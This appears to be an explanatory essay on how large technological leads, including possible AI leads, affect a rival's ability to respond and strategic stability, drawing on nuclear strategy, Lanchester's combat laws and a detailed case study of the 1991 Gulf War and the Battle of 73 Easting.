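# How a large technological lead affects a rival's ability to respond, and what AI capability gaps mean for strategic stability

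## What does it mean to lose the ability to respond?

A capability gap is the difference between what two rivals can do at a given time. Many gaps matter little because the weaker side copies, adapts or finds another way to fight. Strategists worry when a gap grows so wide that the weaker side can no longer respond to an attack at all. Over the past decade or so, researchers have increasingly asked whether artificial intelligence could open such a gap between states, and how fear of one would affect relations among nuclear-armed powers.

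A side's capacity to respond is its ability to detect an attack, decide what to do, pass orders, strike back or defend itself, and recover. Most of the careful thinking about this comes from nuclear strategy, where analysts had to work out what must still function after a surprise attack.

### The five links

In an early and influential analysis, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) of the American research organisation RAND set out six obstacles that any force meant to strike back must overcome. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, gives the American nuclear command system four functions: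 detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending an authenticated order, and keeping control of whatever forces survive. The two lists overlap enough to combine into a chain of five links that applies to any armed force, nuclear or not: detect, decide, communicate, act and recover. All five depend on command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces.

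A hypothetical island state expects a larger neighbour to invade. It has two coastal radars, a minister and a general who must both approve any shot, a string of radio relays, forty anti-ship missiles on trucks, and depots with reloads and repair crews.

The country can fail to stop an invasion even if all forty missiles work. If the neighbour jams the radars, the minister learns of the invasion only when troops enter the harbour. If the radars work, the fleet may still land in thirty minutes while the minister and the general need forty to find each other and agree. Even if they agree in five minutes, dead relays would keep their signed order from reaching the launch crews. If the order arrives and the crews fire, the fleet's defences may shoot down every missile. And if the salvo sinks the first wave, the neighbour may already have burned the depots, leaving the force with nothing to fire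 when the second wave lands the next morning.

The island had the same forty missiles in each case. If its ability to respond depends on five links, and each works nine times in ten independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 percent. If any one link works only one time in ten, the figure drops below 7 percent, and forty more missiles would not fix a failed link such as a dead relay. This calculation is crude because recovery matters only if the war outlasts the first exchange, and because one bomb on a headquarters can end both decision-making and communication.

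A rival can also defeat a link without attacking it, by developing a weapon that the link was not built to handle. The United States and Canada finished a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic in 1957 to spot Soviet bombers. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) recounts that by the same year the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile that could arrive in under thirty minutes and that those radars could not detect. The Air Force did not complete a missile-warning system until 1961.

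The attacker also has the advantage of needing to break only one link in the defender's chain. Wohlstetter stressed that an aggressor can keep weighing the defender's performance at each obstacle and then pick the time and circumstances of the attack. He used the point against the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Rovere's claim assumed that the bombers would get through every link in the chain. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers stood at ten separate points in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

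Defenders can build substitutes for a weak link, but the substitutes bring their own risks. The island could tell its crews to fire at any approaching ship once they have lost contact for an hour. That makes the relays less critical, but if one broke, the crews could fire on a fishing fleet and start a war. American nuclear forces face the same difficulty in meeting what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, that a presidential order must always get through and a weapon must never go off without one. Wohlstetter likewise warned that systems that rely on extremely decentralised control to survive raise the risk of accidents.

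### Losing the means, the will or the war

A side that does not answer an attack may have lost the means to do so. The five links describe this case, and William Borden had it in mind in 1946 when he predicted that nuclear war would be a duel between bases, won by destroying the enemy's "military power of retaliation" (quoted by Michael Gerson in *Strategic Stability*, Colby and Gerson 2013). Analysts now call such an attack a counterforce strike, one meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Gerson contrasts Borden with Bernard Brodie, who expected atomic bombs to fall on cities and saw little use in a surprise attack if retaliation was bound to follow.

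A state can also lose the will to respond while keeping the means. The island's minister may choose not to fire, even with the chain intact, because the neighbour has threatened to flatten the capital if she does. Schaub (2009) describes such choices as comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying. A technological lead can shift this comparison towards complying without destroying any launchers. But the minister can still change her mind next week and fire, which a state with no launchers cannot do.

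A state can also lose a war politically while its forces in the field still have the means and the will to fight. The better-armed neighbour might win every engagement, occupy the island, and go home three years later because its voters will no longer pay for the occupation. Knowing who won a past war therefore tells us little about whether a technological lead took away a rival's capacity to respond. The useful evidence is what the loser could still see, order and fire when it gave up.

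### What people mean by a lead

The word "lead" covers at least three conditions, which writers conflate. A state can have better technology, meaning its laboratories can build something a rival's cannot. It can be some number of months ahead, meaning the rival will take that long to reach today's level. Or it can have better forces in the field, with trained crews, spare parts and plans for using the new equipment. The coalition that beat Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War was ahead in weapons, command and training, which is partly why people still argue about what decided the war.

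Militaries can take a long time to turn better technology into better forces. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a journal roundtable on strategic stability, describes emerging technologies as knowledge and tools that militaries may not yet have fully fielded, though specialised units may have some. Early claims for such tools deserve suspicion. Wohlstetter reported that colleagues who reviewed old estimates for missiles and aircraft found large errors, nearly all of them too optimistic; the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that users overrate a technology's effectiveness early in its life and may later underrate it. Rivals act on what they believe, so an imaginary lead can frighten them as much as a real one.

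A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret, because six months matter more when the technology changes faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading group guide to the book, summarizes his observation that leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader completes that rapid advance, even though the lead in months has stayed the same.

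### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making the attack look like a bad bargain. Schaub distinguishes two ways of doing it: deterrence by denial reduces what the attacker can expect to gain, and deterrence by punishment, or retaliation, raises what the attacker can expect to pay. Roughly, an attack is attractive when

*p* × gain − cost of fighting − *q* × damage from retaliation

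is greater than the value of leaving things as they are, where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *q* the chance that retaliation arrives. Denial works mainly on *p*. It requires forces at or near the likely point of attack that can hurt an invader in the act of defending. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) contrasts these with a tripwire, a small force placed in harm's way so that an attack on it will set off retaliation from elsewhere. Retaliation works through *q*. A technological lead can spoil either: better weapons may overcome the defenders on the beach, and better sensors may find the retaliatory force before it moves.

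For nuclear powers, *q* depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on those weapons. Wohlstetter complained that his contemporaries confused this capability with matching the enemy's arsenal. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground. A side far behind in technology can therefore still deter an attack if enough of its force would survive, while a large lead does not guarantee deterrence if the leader's force is exposed. The system for commanding the force must also survive the attack it is meant to deter, as RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* points out.

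Strategic stability means that no rival has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Pollack, in a paper based on a 2017 talk, calls this two-part definition the traditional one. James Acton, in his chapter of the volume by Colby and Gerson, defines each part more precisely. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a crisis. Acton took this focus on fear of a first strike from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that two states that don't want war may be pushed into one because each thinks waiting is riskier than shooting.

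The term "stability" comes from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers when disturbed. Officials sometimes misuse it to mean friendship. Acton reports three usages: the narrow one above, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and regional or global harmony. He also notes that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and some of it concludes that the classic theory cannot apply directly to China and the United States while American power is so much greater. The narrow definition does not require symmetry, but it does require the weaker side to trust its ability to retaliate. It is far from obvious whether that trust can survive a very large lead.

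On this view, a leader can have reasons to want its rival's forces to survive an attack. Schelling recalled that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told senators he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable retaliatory systems. Some asked why he would not rather have those systems exposed. McNamara answered that the Soviets could not think of attacking the United States unless they believed themselves vulnerable to attack.

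A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival thought to be about to strike, so the attacker has hours or days to act. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. The terms are used loosely, and Horowitz uses both in explaining what strategic stability should make unnecessary. The distinction matters because secure retaliatory forces reduce the fear behind pre-emption but may do much less to reassure a state that expects those forces to be obsolete in five years.

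### Frontier models, AGI and decisive advantage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label without getting any worse. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other writers define these terms differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that can automate most tasks people perform, while Horowitz describes it as AI that can follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. Horowitz also warns that the meanings of such terms keep changing. People once thought a machine that could win at chess or Go would be intelligent, but called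 it programming once it existed. A claim that one country is a year ahead in reaching AGI therefore means little without a definition of AGI.

The term decisive strategic advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In this literature, it means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a sharper test, which is whether the holder has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In terms of the five links, the rivals may still be able to see and decide, but nothing they can do will work.

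Leaving a rival unable to respond requires far more than having the best weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would upend the nuclear balance, from lesser "superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. It also requires more than having the best AI. Grace notes that instances of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled them.

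### Two claims to test

The first claim is that large leads leave rivals unable to respond. The boldest version for AI is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily. On this view, AI speeds up AI research, so the gap keeps widening, and the leader turns its advantage into new weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability, since a gradual gain would give other states time to build their own systems and keep rough parity. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small group with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable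 but unlikely. One reader objected that a group could dominate the world without outproducing it, by overcoming its main armies. The objection has force, and it shifts the dispute from economic output to whether those armies could still respond.

The second claim is that large leads destabilise relations between rivals. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, some leaders who fear an AI-enabled monopoly on power may turn to preventive action. Trinkunas and Lin see a danger of pre-emption if non-nuclear technologies could paralyse a retaliatory strike, though they allow that the same technologies might help restore the balance. Leaders may act before anyone knows whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed state.

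The two claims are in some tension. A state that has lost all ability to respond cannot launch a preventive attack, so a complete lead would make its holder safe from that attack. If both claims are true, the most dangerous time comes before the lead is complete, while the rival can still act but believes it soon will not be able to.

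## How does a technological lead take away an opponent's ability to respond?

An attacker with better technology can stop an opposing army from fighting back while leaving most of that army's weapons intact. It can blind sensors, cut communications, move before the opponent has made a decision, fire from out of reach, or frighten crews away from equipment that still works. These methods reinforce one another, and an army that suffers several at once may fire very few of its weapons even if thousands are still usable.

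### Sensors, relays, range and fear

Attackers often begin with air defences, because every other attack is easier once their aircraft can fly freely. Air defences find aircraft with search radar, which sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. The attacker can hide the echo in radio noise, build aircraft that reflect very little of the signal, or fire a missile that follows the signal back to the radar.

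This kind of edge can vanish and return within a few years. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), the military historian Trevor Dupuy recounts that Israel had unchallenged command of the air in 1967, lost most of that advantage to Soviet-made Arab air defences in 1973, and regained it with better technology over Lebanon in 1982. Blinding an opponent also ties up much of the attacker's own force. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak, 1991) reports that as many as eight electronic-warfare aircraft covered a dozen F-16s on a single raid.

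A technological lead helps an attacker find an opponent's communications exchanges and command posts, often by intercepting their traffic, and then hit them with few bombs. Cutting communications this way isolates units that are still intact. A brigade that has lost contact with its headquarters knows only what it can see. It cannot tell whether its neighbours have retreated, and its commander cannot call for the reserve.

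Longer range lets an attacker inflict losses without taking any. If one side's guns reach thirty kilometres and the other's reach twenty, the outranged side can't return fire from more than twenty kilometres away, even if its guns work perfectly. It has to advance under fire, hide or withdraw.

An attacker can also temporarily disable air defenses by frightening their crews. A radar operator who knows that a missile will follow the radar's beam can switch the radar off. The radar then survives, but the missile battery that depends on it cannot aim for as long as the crew is too afraid to switch it back on. Weaker armies can use fear too. Rochlin and Demchak point to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where relatively primitive opponents shot down expensive helicopters with small arms and portable missiles and forced large changes in tactics.

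### Acting faster than the opponent can decide

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described fighting as a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the OODA loop. He urged commanders to operate inside the opponent's cycle, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

In the hypothetical island state, the minister and general need forty minutes to agree on an order. If the invading fleet changes its landing beach every twenty minutes, each order sends the missile trucks to a beach the fleet has already left. The island never fires at the right place, even though every link in the chain works. After a few such orders, the crews may stop believing headquarters. Boyd sought this further effect. A passage reproduced in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* lists uncertainty, mistrust, confusion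 and panic among the results of getting inside the opponent's loop, and the article itself argues that an opponent can collapse without being annihilated.

Boyd's argument involves more than raw speed, though readers often reduce it to that. INFORMS (2010), the American operations-research society, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification. Orientation is the most detailed part of Boyd's full diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. It combines cultural traditions, earlier experience, new information and analysis, and it directly guides both observation and action. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a case where side B completes its loops faster, but only side A can monitor how its opponent understands the situation. A controls the pace and holds the initiative, although B might recover it if A fails to press the advantage.

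Critics add that armies observe, plan and act all at once, so an enemy has no single loop to get inside, and that waiting is sometimes better. Guerrillas, for example, often slow a war down on purpose. The idea is probably most useful in the narrow case where one side must decide by a deadline that the other side sets.

### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester offered a way to calculate how much a technological lead is worth compared with having more soldiers, in articles published in 1914 that became part of *Aircraft in Warfare*. He contrasted swordsmen, who mostly fight one opponent at a time no matter how many comrades stand behind them, with riflemen, who can all fire at the same target.

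Let *A* be the number of attackers and *B* the number of defenders. Each attacker puts *a* defenders out of action per hour, and each defender puts out *b* attackers, so the defenders lose *aA* an hour and the attackers lose *bB*. As the attackers dwindle, the quantity *aA*² falls at the rate 2*abAB*. As the defenders dwindle, *bB*² falls at exactly the same rate. The difference between them therefore stays constant during the fight:

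*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

If the constant is positive, only the attackers can have survivors at the end. Numbers are squared, while effectiveness is not, because an extra soldier both adds fire and gives the enemy another target to spread its fire over.

Suppose 100 attackers meet 200 defenders whose effectiveness, *b*, is 1. If the attackers are four times as effective, their term is 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the defenders' is 200² = 40,000. The two sides annihilate each other, so a weapon four times as good only makes up for being outnumbered two to one. If the attackers are nine times as effective, their term rises to 90,000 and the difference is 50,000. In that case √(50,000 ÷ 9), or about 75, attackers survive.

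If the attackers have the same fourfold edge but the defenders fight in two halves of 100 that cannot coordinate, the attackers meet them one after the other. The first fight leaves √(30,000 ÷ 4), or about 87 attackers, and the second leaves about 71. The defenders now lose badly with the same soldiers and rifles that earned them a draw when they fought together. Losing the ability to coordinate hurts them as much as if they had stayed united but the attackers' edge had doubled to eightfold, or 59 of the 200 defenders had been eliminated before the battle began.

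MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that dividing an opposing force into *N* parts and beating them one at a time cuts its fighting strength to one *N*th. He also notes that if both sides split and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as for one large battle. Jamming the defenders' radios therefore gives the attackers this advantage only if they keep their own communications and can concentrate their forces against one part at a time.

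Lanchester also used the law to show the limits of a better weapon. He supposed that one machine-gunner could do the damage of sixteen riflemen, and calculated that it would take 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The enemy would concentrate on each gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so each gunner would last a quarter as long.

### How well does the law fit real battles?

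The square law assumes that every soldier can see and hit any enemy, that fire shifts at once from the dead to the living, that effectiveness never changes, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or arrives late. Lanchester knew that land warfare often breaks these conditions. He wrote that the law does not cover concealed or dug-in troops, or fire aimed at an area instead of at individual targets. When both sides fire at areas, the linear law applies, and each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, not the square of its numbers.

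The worked example comes out differently under the linear law. The 100 attackers with a fourfold edge beat the 200 defenders with 50 survivors, whether the defenders fight together or in halves, so concentration gains nothing. Lanchester drew a practical lesson from this by comparing 100 machine-gunners with 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both fire at areas, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and must be defeated. If they rush to close range, they can lose half their number on the way and still win, because 600² is more than sixteen times 100². A side with inferior weapons and superior numbers may therefore have to close in despite very heavy losses, and a technological lead in range or sensors matters partly because it can stop the rush.

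MacKay suggests that a small, advanced force facing many targets may fight under something like Lanchester's linear law even when both sides aim their fire, because the advanced side finds targets easily and the larger side cannot make full use of its numbers. He limits this to the early stages of the fight, after which the smaller force may still lose.

Researchers have found little support for the square law in records of real battles. The strongest support comes from Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that a 2022 re-analysis by Stymfal fitted the square law to American strength there with an *R*² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the linear law scored 0.90 and a logarithmic law 0.94, so laws that disagree about how much numerical strength matters all fit the data fairly closely. The 2025 paper also describes failed attempts to fit the basic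 laws to Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against data on land battles, none of which established the square law. The institute supplied the data for all nine and has its own combat model to defend, but other researchers ran eight of the tests without its knowledge. One of these, *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the square nor the linear law fitted. Lanchester expected aircraft to obey the square law better than armies, because a pilot always aims at a particular machine. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested this on several air campaigns and found no tactical square law, but they did find that attack and defence followed different patterns.

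MacKay expects the law to fit the data poorly because it describes constant slaughter without tactics, and people rarely keep good daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably cover many small engagements. The law is therefore partly untested as well as unsupported. It is still useful for identifying what would have to be true for lost coordination to do so much damage, but not for forecasting a war.

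Effectiveness, *a*, is also hard to determine because it depends on the troops as much as on their equipment. Dupuy calculated that in one German corps' offensive at Kursk, 100 German soldiers were worth 240 comparably equipped Soviet ones, but the Germans still lost the battle because they were outnumbered. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that skilled use of cover and dispersal greatly reduces what advanced weapons can do. Testing a better gun or sensor in a laboratory therefore doesn't give the value of *a*.

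### Can a strike on the leadership paralyse a state?

Lanchester's defenders lose because the attackers defeat them one group at a time. John Warden, an American Air Force colonel whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, hoped to avoid most of the fighting. "The Enemy as a System" (Airpower Journal, 1995) describes a state as five concentric rings: leadership at the centre, then essential systems such as electricity and fuel, then transport and other infrastructure, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Attackers once had to fight inward through the army, but aircraft with precise bombs could strike the inner rings directly. They could also hit many targets in parallel, leaving repair crews and commanders no time to adapt. If bombs could not reach the leaders, attacks on the other rings could still put unbearable pressure on them. Warden expected the state to be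 physically paralysed, unable to direct its forces however many it still had.

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that attacks on leaders and communications rarely produce surrender. Leaders are hard to find and kill, their successors may be no readier to give in, and communications networks offer alternative routes. He argued that bombing coerces a government when it convinces that government its military strategy cannot succeed, which usually means attacking its forces in the field. A critic in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, similarly argues that the hope of one decisive blow has led the American Air Force to neglect long interdiction campaigns, which wear down an army's supplies and reinforcements and have a record of winning wars.

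Warden's defenders can reply that paralysis can succeed without making the government surrender, for example if strikes on the centre stop the army from moving its reserves for three days and the attacker's ground forces win in that time. They can also argue that most of the historical cases date from before bombers could hit dozens of command posts in one night.

The reply is sound, since Pape was mainly asking about the will to continue and Warden about the means. But Warden's theory then needs a different kind of evidence, showing that units wanted orders, could have carried them out, and did not receive them. Paralysis also has a drawback for the attacker, because a strike that cuts every line of communication out of the capital leaves the government unable to order its forces to cease fire.

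### Keeping the ability to respond

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. Suppose that four links in the five-link chain each work 90 percent of the time, and that the attacker has reduced the fifth, the relays, to 50 percent. The whole chain then works about 33 percent of the time. With three independent relay routes, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving, at least one route works 87.5 percent of the time, which raises the chain's success rate to about 57 percent. The benefit depends on the routes being independent, since three cables in one trench can fail together.

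Peacetime budgets discourage such duplication. Rochlin and Demchak describe how managers remove spare capacity, give each task to a specialised unit and connect the units through electronic networks. The resulting system looks efficient but can be "brittle" in war. It is powerful while intact, but badly weakened once an enemy breaks a critical link. Advanced militaries are more vulnerable to this kind of failure than simple ones, so the side with the technological lead may have the more fragile command system.

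Dispersal protects forces by denying the attacker a concentrated target. In MacKay's version of Lanchester's linear law, which models unaimed fire, spreading guns over twice the area halves the average damage from each random shell. Guns hidden in woods have a further advantage if they can aim at an enemy who can only shell the woods at random. However, an attacker who acquires better sensors can find the scattered guns and destroy them group by group. The defenders then need to regroup quickly, which requires the communications that the attacker is trying to cut.

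Delegated authority lets a local commander act without waiting for headquarters, so an attacker cannot stop the whole response by destroying a single office. Rochlin and Demchak observe that Napoleon's army consisted of many similar units that could keep fighting, at some level, after enormous losses, and that he expected them to fight on alone if messages failed. By the end of the Second World War, radio had made American forces stronger as a whole but left individual units less able to fight if coordination broke down. Boyd's diagram includes the older practice as what he called implicit guidance, in which people who share training and experience can act on their understanding of a situation without a separate decision. This takes years of preparation, so a government cannot improvise it once the bombing has begun.

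Standing orders tell a unit beforehand what to do in given circumstances, such as holding a bridge until relieved. They are very hard to disrupt because they don't depend on a working radio. But they are written for expected situations, and an attacker can create a different one. The island's crews have orders to fire after an hour without contact, so the neighbour could jam their radios and send old freighters in first to make them empty their launchers. Decentralised control also risks the accidents that Wohlstetter feared, which are far more serious when the weapons are nuclear. A government that fears a coup has another reason to keep authority in the capital, which leaves an attacker fewer links to cut.

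## What decided the Gulf War of 1991: weapons, command or training?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year with six weeks of bombing and a ground attack that lasted about 100 hours. Of some 795,000 Coalition troops, about 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts this loss rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40. The most accurate published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, the next by six, and most by more than ten.

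Few people had doubted that the Coalition would win, so the puzzle is why it lost so few troops in the attack. Some observers credited its weapons. Others thought the Iraqis were badly trained, outnumbered or unwilling to fight. A third possibility is that bombing had cut the Iraqi army off from its commanders, as Warden had hoped when he drafted the air campaign.

### What the bombing broke and what it left

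Iraq's air defences were weaker than they looked. *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, published by From Balloons to Drones, counts 58 batteries of surface-to-air missiles, enough to cover important targets only thinly, and adds that most Iraqi radars could not detect stealth aircraft. The Coalition quickly crippled this system and destroyed key parts of the command network. It then bombed for more than a month almost unopposed. Rochlin and Demchak describe critics who thought the war looked more like a structured training exercise after the first few days.

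The most detailed account is the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), five volumes that the US Air Force commissioned and Eliot Cohen directed. Using its figures, Biddle estimates that Iraq lost about 48 percent of its tanks in the area before the ground attack, 30 percent of its armoured troop carriers and just under 60 percent of its artillery. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, puts the loss of tanks and troop carriers at only 20 percent. Some units lost nearly every tank, while the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite force, lost less than 24 percent. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. According to the survey's summary, which Biddle quotes, the loss of equipment "was not decisive in any direct way".

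Iraqi command was damaged but still worked in places. After the ground attack began, Iraq protected its retreat by moving roughly five divisions across the path of the main American advance, facing the direction the Americans came from. The loss of command posts and the constant threat from aircraft slowed large movements and encouraged units to fight from fixed positions. But the high command could still choose where to fight and get troops there, so it was not paralyzed in the way Warden had in mind.

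### The Battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February, in a sandstorm, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division near a north-south map line called 73 Easting. The regiment, a heavily armed scouting force, had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle, a mix of M1A1 tanks and lighter Bradley fighting vehicles. One group of 21 vehicles destroyed 37 Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and suffered some 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

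The Iraqis did fight. Their bullets hit American vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the attackers had passed, then fired rockets at them from behind. The Tawakalna Division counterattacked after dark. Bourque (1997), in *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War*, describes tougher resistance farther along the division's line, where one Iraqi brigade held an American brigade to four kilometres in twelve hours. Iraqi fire also damaged nine of the thirteen Bradleys in an American cavalry unit there.

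At 73 Easting, though, nobody warned the front-line crews to get ready. Bourque concludes that their division commander knew by early morning that a large American force was approaching. Many of the crews were outside their vehicles, sheltering from aircraft. In one sector 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to his.

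This comes close to the evidence that Warden's theory needs, since willing troops with working weapons received no orders in time. Bourque suggests that the Americans may have advanced faster than the division could issue orders, the kind of advantage Boyd described, or that the staff may not have thought of alerting the crews. Biddle's account points towards poor training. The Iraqi observation posts apparently sent nothing before the Americans destroyed them, and nobody acted on their silence. A one-word radio message would have been enough warning, and commanders can agree beforehand to treat a scout's silence as an alarm, which works even if the scout is dead.

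### Explanations that fall short

Biddle argued that each of the usual explanations predicts something that did not happen. If bombing had already won the war, few Iraqis should have been left to resist, but he counted at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in units that fought back. In 1967, Arab forces with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, the 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles, but the Coalition lost only about 40.

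Better tanks alone do not seem to explain the low American losses. The US Marines mostly drove M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights, yet they lost a smaller share of their tanks than the better-equipped Army did. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles to a skilled resident force using simulated T-72s. The mock battles are weaker evidence, because the resident force also knew the ground.

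The Coalition's "left hook" around the Iraqi flank does not explain the outcome either, because the main battles against the Republican Guard were frontal attacks on prepared positions. Numbers also fail to explain it, since at Medina Ridge an American brigade attacked and destroyed an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size without losing a soldier.

Poor Iraqi training is a better explanation, and Biddle makes it part of his own. But the British who fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines who fought Argentine conscripts in 1982 were also much more skilled than their opponents, and their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's. Biddle admits that skill is hard to measure, so he cannot rule out that the gap was wider in 1991 and argues only that nobody had shown it was.

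Adding these causes together does not easily explain so extreme a result. If each cause contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present, the explanation requires either many causes or a few very powerful ones, and the evidence for each looked weak.

### How better weapons punished mistakes

Biddle himself argues that advanced weapons made mistakes far more damaging. The Guard's crews had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. Against infantry with light machine guns, this mistake would have done harm but might not have been disastrous, whereas it was usually fatal against tanks that could hit a target 3,000 metres away. The sand piles revealed the Iraqi positions on an otherwise flat desert, and American crews saw shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it, then continue into the distance.

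Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American gunners see through the sandstorm. But the sights could not detect a tank hidden below ground level, and the M1A1's gun could not shoot through enough solid earth to hit one. The Iraqis would therefore have removed much of the American advantage by digging in properly, without any new equipment.

Air power also helped the ground troops indirectly. Iraqi crews learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so fewer men stayed in them, and many got used to running for shelter at the first explosion. When American tanks opened fire, some crews mistook the fire for an air raid and left their vehicles. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time, which helps explain why the Marines' older tanks did so well.

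Bourque reports that the empty Iraqi tanks' cold engines did not show up on thermal sights, and that troops of the 1st Infantry Division, who took over the attack that night, drove past some of them. Iraqi infantry and tanks then attacked from behind. In the confusion, American crews destroyed five tanks and four Bradleys from their own side.

The attackers' training also mattered, because they needed skill to exploit the defenders' mistakes. At the Battle of 73 Easting, the American regiment kept a tight formation through a sandstorm, and 85 percent of its shots hit.

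### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers had reconstructed 73 Easting from documents, surveys of the battlefield and interviews with participants. Biddle ran this reconstruction in Janus, a US Army combat simulation that tracks individual weapons and includes chance. He kept the historical deployments and movements but varied whether the Iraqis had dug in properly, whether their scouts gave warning, whether the Americans had thermal sights, and whether the Coalition controlled the air. In one more run, he spread out the American formation.

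The Janus simulation gives all troops American-level skill unless the user adds errors. In the historical case, the simulated Iraqis therefore made only two mistakes, poor positions and no warning, and were otherwise much more skilled than the real ones. The result was still close to the real battle. The Americans lost two vehicles instead of one, and the Iraqis lost 86 instead of 113.

| Simulated case | American advantages | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
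|---|---|---|---|
| Historical conditions | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Both errors corrected | Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| Only positions corrected | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| No thermal sights, one error | Air supremacy | Poor positions | 39 |
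| No thermal sights, both errors | Air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Neither advantage | None of the two | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Poorly trained US formation | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting both errors raised American losses to more than 70 percent of the force and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. But correcting the positions alone raised American losses by only three vehicles, and correcting the warning alone added almost none. If the two effects had just added up, correcting both would have raised American losses to about five vehicles.

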